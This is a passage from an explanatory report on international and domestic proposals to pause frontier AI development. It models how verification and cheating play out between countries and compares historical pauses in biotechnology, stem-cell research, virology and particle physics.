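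Limits on computing power would soon become ineffective if research continued. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. At that rate, a single chip could do the work of 16 after two and a half years, or after about 19 months at the more recent estimate of sixfold a year. Inspectors would eventually have to monitor ordinary computers, which Scher and colleagues consider undesirable and perhaps impossible. A single discovery could also bring several years' progress at once, and a different approach to AI might not need large numbers of chips at all.

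They would therefore ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. They expect the ban to affect only the thousands or tens of thousands of people with the necessary skills. Governments would interview these researchers, encourage whistleblowers and check that permitted training runs used only approved methods. Work on self-driving cars and other narrow uses of AI could continue.

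A research ban would be much harder to verify than a limit on training. Inspectors can find a large data centre by its electricity use, but a few researchers can work out an idea on paper. A ban that missed some of this work could still be useful, because many of the biggest past gains appeared only in large models.

The AI Futures Project's main objections to Plan S, given in *A short summary of AI 2040*, are that a complete pause would almost certainly fall apart within years or decades and could not stop every secret project. Scher and colleagues accept that a pause could fail in either way. The agreement they propose leaves existing chips in place, so a country that broke it openly might build superintelligence quickly. Dismantling the chips and the chip factories could give other countries a decade or more to respond, but the world would lose the use of today's AI.

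Scher and colleagues thought their proposed agreement would work if governments adopted it immediately, but warned that advances in AI could make it less effective. AI already helps with AI research, so governments that adopted the agreement now might also have to control how people used existing models, which would require much more intrusive inspection.

### Thresholds in place of dates

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed a joint limit that depends on capability. In August 2026, he told reporters that developers should start building tools to coordinate the pace of AI across companies and countries, according to Fortune. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI chief scientist argues for AI research slowdown* (2026) reports that in September he called for voluntary slowdowns to become "commonplace" until the industry had safety standards.

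On 22 November, Pachocki suggested a more specific rule, according to Reuters' *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric*. Developers would agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI well enough to meet a specified standard. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supported the idea.

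Such a threshold stays equally strict as methods improve, unlike a cap on computing power, because better methods only bring the developer to the limit sooner. But perplexity mainly measures pretraining. A limit on perplexity alone would still allow progress through reinforcement learning, so the other measurements matter a great deal.

The proposal does not aim for a particular delay. If researchers met the monitoring standard before any developer reached the limit, there would be no delay, and if they never met it, developers would have to stay below the limit indefinitely. Business Standard's *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* notes that Pachocki named neither the first limit nor a starting date. He thinks AI could drive major advances in training methods as early as 2027, which leaves little time to agree on a limit and a date.

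Altman suggested discussing perplexity under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed on 29 September. According to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*, Trump called the accord "morally binding", and it relies mainly on the companies to regulate themselves. No Chinese company signed it. OpenAI says it will also argue for compatible international standards on when development should slow or stop.

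### The shrinking time to respond

An agreement can survive some cheating if the other side has time to respond. In Gan's version of a joint pause, the leading country and the follower both stop capability research at the Automated Coder but continue safety research, so the gap between their models does not change. But their computing power keeps growing, so the later a follower cheats, the faster it catches up. A follower that secretly restarted its research at the beginning of the pause would catch up with the leader in 12 months. If it restarted a year later, it would need 8.6 months, and after two years, 5.7 months.

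The leader has to discover the cheating and restart its own research before the follower overtakes it. If the follower starts cheating in month 12 and inspectors find out ten months later, the follower will already have been ahead for more than a month.

Gan then asks when both countries would pay for enough monitoring to prevent this. In the example, each country's payoff combines the risk of catastrophe, the cost of development and the benefit of controlling advanced AI. Gan's illustrative values give each country 2.5 if both comply and 1.0 if both race. A country that cheats and is not caught in time gets 3.2, and its rival gets 0.6. If the rival finds out in time, it resumes development and both get 1.0.

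If cheaters are caught in time with probability $q$, complying is at least as good as cheating when

$$2.5 \ge 1.0\,q + 3.2\,(1-q)$$

This requires $q$ to be at least 32%. Suppose that inspectors discover cheating at an average rate of $m$ times a month, and that the other country has $w$ months to respond. The chance of discovery in time is $1 - e^{-mw}$, so the monitoring rate must satisfy

$$m \ge \frac{0.383}{w}$$

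Halving the time to respond doubles the monitoring needed. Each country pays $27m$ for monitoring, and each gains 1.5 by cooperating instead of racing. Neither will pay more than it gains, so $m$ can be at most $1.5/27$, or 0.0556. Both conditions can hold only if

$$w \ge \frac{0.383}{0.0556} \approx 6.9 \text{ months}$$

In month 18 the follower would need 7.1 months to catch up, and cooperation is still slightly better than racing, even after each country pays for monitoring. The catch-up time falls below 6.9 months in month 18.9. After that, the countries could still monitor each other enough to deter cheating, but the monitoring would cost more than they gain from the agreement.

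The table shows how the result changes in a pause meant to last 36 months.

| Example | Catch-up time the agreement needs | Last month in which it can hold |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 6.9 months | 18.9 |
| The leader takes two months to restart | 8.9 months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research, and inspectors verify it | 5.4 months | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 3.4 months | 31.8 |
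| Monitoring costs twice as much | 13.8 months | Never |

Verified safety research makes cooperation safer, so countries gain more from complying and have less reason to cheat. Each country is also willing to pay more for monitoring. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement does not break down in month 31.8. From then on, the pause will end before a cheater could catch up, so the calculation no longer applies.

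The number of months depends heavily on Gan's invented payoffs, and the monitoring in the example is weak. At the minimum level of monitoring, a country that cheated would have only a 32% chance of being caught, and Gan relies on that risk to deter cheating.

Gan also assumes that a country gains a decisive advantage as soon as it overtakes its rival's frozen models. If the follower cheated from the first day and the leader waited the full 36 months, the leader would still reach TED-AI first, so cheating would matter only if the follower could do something important with its temporary lead.

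An agreement is harder to maintain between more equal rivals. A follower with as much computing power as the leader but six months behind would need only 4.4 months to catch up, so at the original monitoring cost the agreement could not begin. If the countries had equally capable models, a cheater would be ahead immediately. An agreement could still work if a small lead were not decisive. For example, if a cheater needed a year of full-speed progress to gain a decisive advantage, the agreement could hold until month 12.4.

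This is a problem for any agreement that caps capability and lets followers catch up to the cap. Such an agreement would remove the leader's advantage, which might make it attractive to China, but it would also leave both countries less time to respond to cheating.

### What Plan A would change

Plan A's five-year pause is much longer than any in the table, but its limits on computing power would slow the loss of response time. Gan assumes two doublings a year, and Plan A would allow one. In Gan's original example, the agreement could then hold for at least 38 months instead of 18.9, which is still less than five years. If monitoring also cost half as much, the agreement could hold for about six years.

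Chip inspections would help more. Gan assumes that a cheater secretly runs its entire normal research programme, whereas Plan A is meant to leave a cheater with about 1.5% of its chips. Gan's equations imply that a follower with so little research compute, and no way to add more, would need almost three years to catch up with a leader paused at the Automated Coder. It would take just as long if it started later, because its computing power would not have grown.

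However, Plan A would pause at a higher level of capability. In Gan's model, the same chips do research ten times as fast at the TED-AI level as at the Automated Coder level, so even a small hidden project could become dangerous much sooner. Plan A would allow more use of AI before the pause, but it would need better inspections than an agreement that pauses development earlier.

Monitoring may also cost less than Gan assumes. In the example, monitoring initially uses up more than half of each country's gain from cooperation. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* reports an estimate that the initial equipment would cost less than $10 billion and add at most 1% to the cost of each new data centre. Neither figure includes what a government might lose by letting a rival inspect its most important computers.

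### Risk after a joint pause

A year-long joint pause may reduce risk only slightly more than a year-long pause by the leader alone. In Gan's simulations, a 12-month joint pause lowers the world's chance of catastrophe from 80% to 27%, compared with 29% if only the leader pauses. But a joint pause can last longer. The leader can pause alone for only 12 months before the follower overtakes it, while two countries that both comply can pause for years.

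If the first country to reach TED-AI ends the danger from both, the risk is 7% after 24 months of joint pause and safety research, and 2.3% after 36 months. But if both countries continue to TED-AI, the risk after a 24-month pause is 79%, because the follower has done less safety research and still has to pass through the most dangerous levels of capability.

The gap between 7% and 79% is a strong reason to decide in advance what happens when a pause ends. Governments that agreed only to a two-year pause would gain little in the second case. They would also need common safety standards for the restart, or an agreement that only one project would continue.

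### Whether countries would want to cheat

In Gan's example, each country would prefer to cheat if nobody were watching. Carlsmith questions whether this has to be true of AI. If building superintelligence first carries a 50% chance that everyone dies, a country may not want to build it even when its rival has stopped. Carlsmith imagines that the risk would be 10% if both countries went slowly. A country that rushed ahead alone would then raise its own risk of extinction from 10% to 50%, which might be worse than sharing control of the future.

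The two countries are then in what game theorists call a stag hunt. Each prefers to hold back if it trusts the other to do so, but races if it expects the other to race, so mutual suspicion can produce a race that neither wants.

Carlsmith's figures reverse the result of Gan's example. Gan gives a country that cheats successfully a 20% chance of catastrophe. If that chance is 50%, the value of cheating falls from 3.2 to 1.7, below the 2.5 for complying, so neither country needs to be monitored to deter it from cheating. With Gan's other values unchanged, cheating is worth less than complying once the chance of catastrophe exceeds 34%.

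But greater danger can also make an agreement harder to keep. If a race carries an 80% risk, a country that discovers cheating may prefer to stay paused, so its threat to restart would not deter cheating. Using the risks from the takeoff simulations, Gan finds that the agreement can work only between months 6.1 and 10.4. By then, safety research has made restarting less dangerous, and catching up would still take a cheater long enough for the agreement to work.

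Governments' beliefs about the danger matter as much as the danger itself. Carlsmith points out that leaders who do not take the risk seriously will race regardless of what their rivals do. He is fairly pessimistic about regulation within one country and more pessimistic about international restraint, which might also concentrate power or help authoritarian governments. But he thinks even limited or temporary success could make a significant difference.

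### Who would go first

Amodei calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable" and has focused on slowing AI through American law. Lifland reads Amodei's November essay as implying that the right domestic choices could make the risks very small. Lifland disagrees because he thinks safety would take many years of slower development, far longer than America's lead over China.

In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) also rejects a pause, arguing that developers would resume later in a worse position. But Leicht expects governments to try to control the speed of AI development soon, and warns that they may choose a poor method if nobody has worked out a better one.

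The AI Futures Project's scenario put international coordination before serious regulation at home, but in August the project proposed that the United States act before there is an agreement. Lifland would stop American research on more capable AI as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States was serious, and then negotiate Plan A or Plan S. If China insisted on racing, American developers would resume, as slowly as they could without losing.

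A milder first step would be to let companies use only 15% of their computing power to improve capabilities from January 2027. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) estimates that this would delay the intelligence explosion by about a year. Larsen and Dean say that a year is probably not enough to prevent an AI takeover, and that governments should therefore use it to establish a longer-lasting agreement. Governments would have to negotiate very quickly, since the checks in Plan A alone would take one to two years to prepare.

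Astral Codex Ten reports that the AI Futures Project thinks China might agree to Plan A because it shares many American worries and is behind, so an enforced tie would be attractive. The project still puts the chance of something like Plan A happening at only 5–20%.

Neither the US nor the Chinese government has proposed a joint pause. Trump rejected Amodei's call for a slowdown in September, and the Chinese state newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance, according to the blogger Alberto. Amodei had proposed that democratic countries coordinate first, so the newspaper's reaction is weak evidence of how China would respond to an agreement on equal terms.

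Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that Trump and President Xi Jinping set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" at a summit in late September, which was due to meet by November. They also agreed on a channel for AI incidents, according to Stan (2026) in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. The channel could eventually ease the suspicion Carlsmith describes, but it does not limit development.

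Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed that people must always take part in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. The Chinese news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), said Xi had called on both countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control.

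During the same trip, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" and anything that would "control or stifle" the technology. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that competition would continue and that American companies needed to keep their lead (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The United States was also tightening limits on China's access to chips.

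American policy could change after the Democrats' victories in the November midterm elections. Democratic Representative Yassamin Ansari has already called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development. According to Business Standard, the new Congress may clash with Trump, who has opposed broad restrictions.

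## What pauses in other technologies did to timing and leadership

No government has paused frontier AI development, so most estimates of what a pause would do depend on assumptions. But governments and scientists have paused work on other technologies, and some of those pauses ended long enough ago to show whether results were delayed, whether someone else took the lead, and whether progress later caught up.

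### Recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA is genetic material made by joining pieces from different organisms. On 26 July 1974, *Science* published a letter in which a group of American scientists asked their colleagues to stop some experiments with it until they understood the dangers. According to *Trust in Science*, the letter covered experiments that put genes for antibiotic resistance or bacterial toxins into self-copying DNA, and experiments that combined self-copying DNA with DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* reports that many scientists protested but all complied.

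The pause lasted seven months, until a conference at Asilomar, California, on 24–27 February 1975 (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025, *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*). Most participants there agreed to resume under strict guidelines. Paul Berg, who helped write the letter and organise the conference, recalls in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (2004) that useful products took longer to appear than scientists at the conference had predicted. The only cause he mentions is that putting genes to use proved unexpectedly hard. He does not estimate the moratorium's own effect, which was probably small because most experiments could continue.

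No other country took the lead, but one researcher fell behind because of caution. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) describes how Janet Mertz, a student in Berg's laboratory, planned to clone genes from a tumour virus in bacteria but gave up the plan in 1971 after another scientist warned that the bacteria might spread cancer. In 1973 a fellow student, John Morrow, cloned animal genes in bacteria with Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer. Cohen and Boyer later received the patents on the basic method.

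Stanford University filed for those patents in November 1974, in the middle of the moratorium, and Boyer co-founded Genentech in 1976. Yi adds that a university team broke the new safety rules in the race to clone the insulin gene. So scientists kept to a seven-month pause before there was an industry, but some broke the rules that followed once there was money to be made.

There is no sign of a sudden jump when the moratorium ended. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued binding rules for the research it funded in June 1976, the same day the Cambridge, Massachusetts, city council debated a complete ban that would have covered Harvard and MIT (Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"* (2015)). The NIH relaxed its rules over the following years as the feared accidents did not happen.

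### Human embryonic stem cells

The best measurements come from a restriction on funding for research on human embryonic stem cells, which can develop into any type of cell in the body. Researchers at the University of Wisconsin first isolated these cells in 1998. In August 2001, President George W. Bush limited federal funding to cell lines that already existed, because making new ones destroys embryos. Scientists could still use private or state money to study any line.

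Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, estimated what American scientists would have done without the limits. To measure how much research built on earlier discoveries, they counted later citations to 16 important stem-cell papers from before the policy. For comparison, they used RNA interference, a way of switching genes off that American laboratories had also pioneered in 1998. It had spread abroad at a similar rate, and the policy did not affect it.

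In simplified form, let $S$ be the ratio of American to foreign papers that build on the stem-cell discoveries, and $R$ the same ratio for RNA interference. The estimated effect is

$$\frac{S_{\text{after}}/S_{\text{before}}}{R_{\text{after}}/R_{\text{before}}}$$

A result of 1 means the American share changed just as it did in the comparison field, and 0.4 means American output was 60% lower than expected.

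American output was about 51% below the expected level in 2001, 59% below it in 2002–2003 and 29% below it in 2004–2007. The gap was widest in 2003, and by 2007 it was too small to distinguish from zero.

The decline began before most research done under the new policy could have been published. Furman and colleagues attribute the early part of the decline to uncertainty after the 2000 election, when the new administration put grant applications on hold. If they are right, expecting a restriction can slow research before anyone knows what it will be.

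The recovery came partly from universities with other sources of money. Output from the top 25 American universities recovered almost completely, while other institutions recovered only in part. Harvard set up a stem-cell institute in 2004 and had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006, though it had to keep this work physically separate from anything federally funded. The number of papers Americans wrote with foreign colleagues fell in 2001 and then returned to the expected level. The first state grants arrived in December 2005, too late to start the recovery.

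Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015) looked at a longer period in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States* and found no significant overall loss. They counted 1,847 papers published up to 2010 and compared each group of countries' share of those papers with its share in two other fields. A paper with authors in several countries counted once for each country.

| Authors based in | Human embryonic stem cells | Other stem cells | RNA interference |
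|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 34% | 29% | 34% |
| 34 countries with flexible rules | 54% | 43% | 37% |
| 10 countries with restrictive rules | 11% | 28% | 25% |

The two studies are compatible. Vakili and colleagues also found an early lag, but scientists published only 42 papers on these cells in the first five years, so even a severe American shortfall in that period hardly affects the decade's total.

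The countries that lost ground over the decade had restrictive rules, and most of them, such as Germany and Japan, made the research illegal. Countries with flexible rules gained. The United States, which limited only one source of money, stayed far ahead of Britain, which came second with 8%. The limit therefore changed who led much less than a ban did, although the countries that banned the research may have differed in other ways.

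The policy did reduce the American research it targeted, which was the making of new cell lines. A 2014 study by Moon and Cho, which Vakili and colleagues discuss, found that the American share of this research fell significantly, while countries with flexible rules did more of it. Interviews suggest one reason is that scientists in China, India and Brazil saw American reluctance as a chance to make their mark in a new field. In the earlier sections' models of AI development, a follower slows down when the leader stops because it has less to copy, but these followers had a reason to try harder.

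Neither study measures how much later any treatment or discovery arrived. Furman and colleagues found no significant change in worldwide output relative to RNA interference, but their method, designed to compare countries, could easily miss a delay to the whole field.

### Dangerous viruses and a particle collider

In October 2014 the US government stopped new funding for "gain-of-function" experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious in mammals. It asked scientists who already had federal grants for such work to pause voluntarily, and later exempted some projects. The NIH lifted the pause in December 2017, and the health department began to review such proposals individually.

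The dates do not show how much research the pause prevented, or whether laboratories elsewhere took it over. Finding out would require a comparison like the one for stem cells, and this research has no obvious milestone that could be dated. The case resembles Asilomar in that researchers restarted under tighter rules.

The Superconducting Super Collider was to be an 87-kilometre ring in Texas that would smash protons together at 40 trillion electronvolts. One of its main goals was to find the Higgs boson, a particle that the standard theory of particle physics predicted but nobody had observed. Congress cancelled the project in October 1993, after the government had spent about $2 billion and the expected cost had passed $10 billion. CERN, the European laboratory near Geneva, approved the Large Hadron Collider, with about a third of the energy, in December 1994 and announced the discovery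 of the Higgs on 4 July 2012.

If the American machine had started around the turn of the century, as planned, it would probably have found the particle years before CERN did. Nobody can say exactly how many years, because the project was already falling behind schedule. Leadership clearly moved to Europe, but slowly. An older American collider, the Tevatron, remained the most powerful in the world until late 2009. The United States never built a replacement, and many American physicists went to work on the European machine.

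This is the same arithmetic as in the two-developer example, but with a gap of perhaps a decade instead of six months. The delay was long because only one other organisation could do the work, and it needed 18 years even though it already had a tunnel.

### Looking for a jump after the pause

There is no evidence in these four cases of the jump that people fear from a hardware overhang. Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher at AI Impacts, searched more widely in *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* Heninger looked for cases in which something outside a technology, such as a war or a law, interrupted a clear upward trend while an important input kept improving. A case counted only if the better input then produced unusually fast growth back towards the old trend.

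Heninger went through several hundred graphs from a database with 135 entries on the cost and production of technologies and from 21 case studies of technical records. The nearest match was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939, when the Second World War diverted industry to other uses, and did not resume properly until 1963. In the meantime, engines had improved greatly and jet engines had become available to private buyers. Once drivers put jet engines in cars, the record rose very fast for two years, then stalled again without quite reaching the old trend.

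Fibre-optic cables fit the pattern better, but their progress paused because the next design needed three changes at once, not because anyone outside the field had stopped it. AI Impacts similarly attributes the uneven progress of particle accelerators to the limits of old designs and the arrival of new ones. That explanation omits the role of Congress, which prevented what would have been a very large advance.

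Prohibition also looked like a promising test case, because the United States banned alcohol from 1920 to 1933 while manufacturing improved. Heninger could not find comparable alcohol prices from before and after the ban. Americans drank less after it than before, which does not suggest a sudden fall in cost.

Heninger concludes that after a pause, AI would probably progress at the same speed as before or more slowly, though a jump is plausible enough to worry about. Governments rarely lift a ban completely. Asilomar, for example, was followed by rules. (Heninger describes the 1974 moratorium as covering all recombinant DNA experiments, but the letter calling for it named only two types.) A ban also drives away investors, who may return quickly, and talented people, who may not. A pause would probably also slow progress in graphics chips, because AI companies are major customers for them,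 whereas racing cars had no effect on the market for jet engines.

Heninger does not say how many of the several hundred graphs test the idea. A graph tests it only if an outside event stopped progress while an important input kept improving. In the one clear case, progress sped up afterwards. The search is good evidence that such jumps are rare in the history of technology, but much weaker evidence about what follows a pause that meets these conditions.

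A commenter on the AI Impacts blog raises the related objection that most technologies depend mainly on research into the technology itself, which stops during a pause, while AI may depend mainly on computing power, which could keep getting cheaper. Commenters on the LessWrong copy of *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* also discuss the US navy between the world wars, which may have grown unusually fast after a pause. Other great powers' navies did not, and navy size probably reflects international tension more than technology.

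### Technologies that societies put off

Katja Grace, who co-founded AI Impacts, argues in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) that societies often hold back valuable technologies, though many people in AI think nobody can do so for long. Her examples include nuclear power, geoengineering, genetically modified food and the genetic modification of people. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium was killing about 500,000 people a year. Countries with different cultures have often settled on similar restrictions without signing any agreement, which Grace takes as evidence that they would not necessarily treat AI as a race.

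AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* gives figures for three such cases. Geoengineering to limit global warming might be worth $1–10 trillion a year and cost a thousandth of that. Safety regulation raised the cost of building American nuclear plants about tenfold. Deliberately infecting volunteers to test covid vaccines might have brought the vaccines forward by more than a month. In each case, social norms discouraged people from going ahead, and regulators had little reason to take risks, because people blame them for accidents and give them little credit for successes.

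The essay's main doubt is that AI companies can charge for what they build, whereas most of the benefit of a cooler planet or cleaner air goes to the public, so no single company gave up trillions of dollars in earlier pauses. In a comment on *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia*, a reader adds that a company can train and release an AI system within a year and might recover its costs a few years later, far sooner than the owner of a nuclear plant could.

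The most direct reply to Grace's view comes from Matthew Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), the founders of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all work and so has a stake in the answer. In *The future of AI is already written*, they argue that nuclear power was easy to give up because coal and gas do the same job. Nuclear weapons had no such substitute, and many countries built them. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early 19th century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. American controls on strong encryption collapsed within five years in the 1990s as the software spread over the internet.

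They accept human cloning as a real exception, but say it would take decades to give any country an advantage. Some people once thought cloning was inevitable. In *The myth of technological inevitability*, Karpf quotes a 1997 *Wired* article in which Microsoft's chief technology officer called fear of clones "just another form of racism".

The two sides disagree less about delay than about whether a society can give up a technology for good. Matthew Barnett and colleagues say that a ban may delay a very useful technology but cannot prevent it. Their examples of simultaneous invention suggest when the delay would be short. Hans von Ohain reportedly ran a jet engine in Germany in March 1937, and Frank Whittle ran one in England that April, without either knowing of the other's work. If von Ohain had stopped, the jet engine would have arrived about a month later. By contrast, after Alexander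 Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, nobody made a serious effort to develop penicillin as a drug until 1939, as Grace points out. The length of the delay depends on whether a second group is already working hard on the problem, and in AI several are.

### How closely the cases resemble AI

| Technology | Commercial value at the time of the pause | Who else could do it | How easily others could copy it | Does it speed up its own development? |
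|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Large, but years away | A few laboratories, soon many | Easily, from published methods | Somewhat, as a research tool |
| Embryonic stem cells | Hoped for, not yet real | A handful of laboratories, soon dozens of countries | With skill and access to cell lines | No |
| Gain-of-function viruses | Very little | Specialised laboratories in several countries | With skill and secure facilities | No |
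| Super Collider | Almost none | CERN | Only with billions of dollars and many years | No |
| Frontier AI | Very large and immediate | Several American and Chinese companies | Partly, but only with enough chips | Yes |

Asilomar is the example people most often want to repeat, but AI differs from it most in the conditions that made it work. Berg attributes its success to scientists raising the alarm themselves and reaching agreement before entrenched opposition could form. He doubts that the same approach would work for disputes involving commercial interests. Some AI developers have raised the alarm themselves, but they are also competing for customers and investors.

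Like advanced AI, the Super Collider was too expensive for most of the world to build. If only one company could train frontier models, stopping it might delay AI for many years. A pause covering every developer with enough chips to train them would come closer to that case than any pause by Anthropic alone.

The US restriction on stem cell research is the closest comparison to a restriction on AI in one leading country. The United States produced perhaps half as much research as expected for three years but still ranked first over the decade. However, its scientists could turn to donors, state governments and foreign partners. A law against large training runs would block those alternatives at home, so its effects might be more like those of the German and Japanese bans. Merely withdrawing government money would hardly slow AI, because private companies pay for most of it.

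American stem-cell researchers also had several years to recover. They could read foreign discoveries in journals and build on them immediately, and being ahead did not in itself make the leading laboratories faster at research. An AI developer that loses the lead may have neither advantage, because its rivals keep many of their methods secret and can use their better models to build the next ones.
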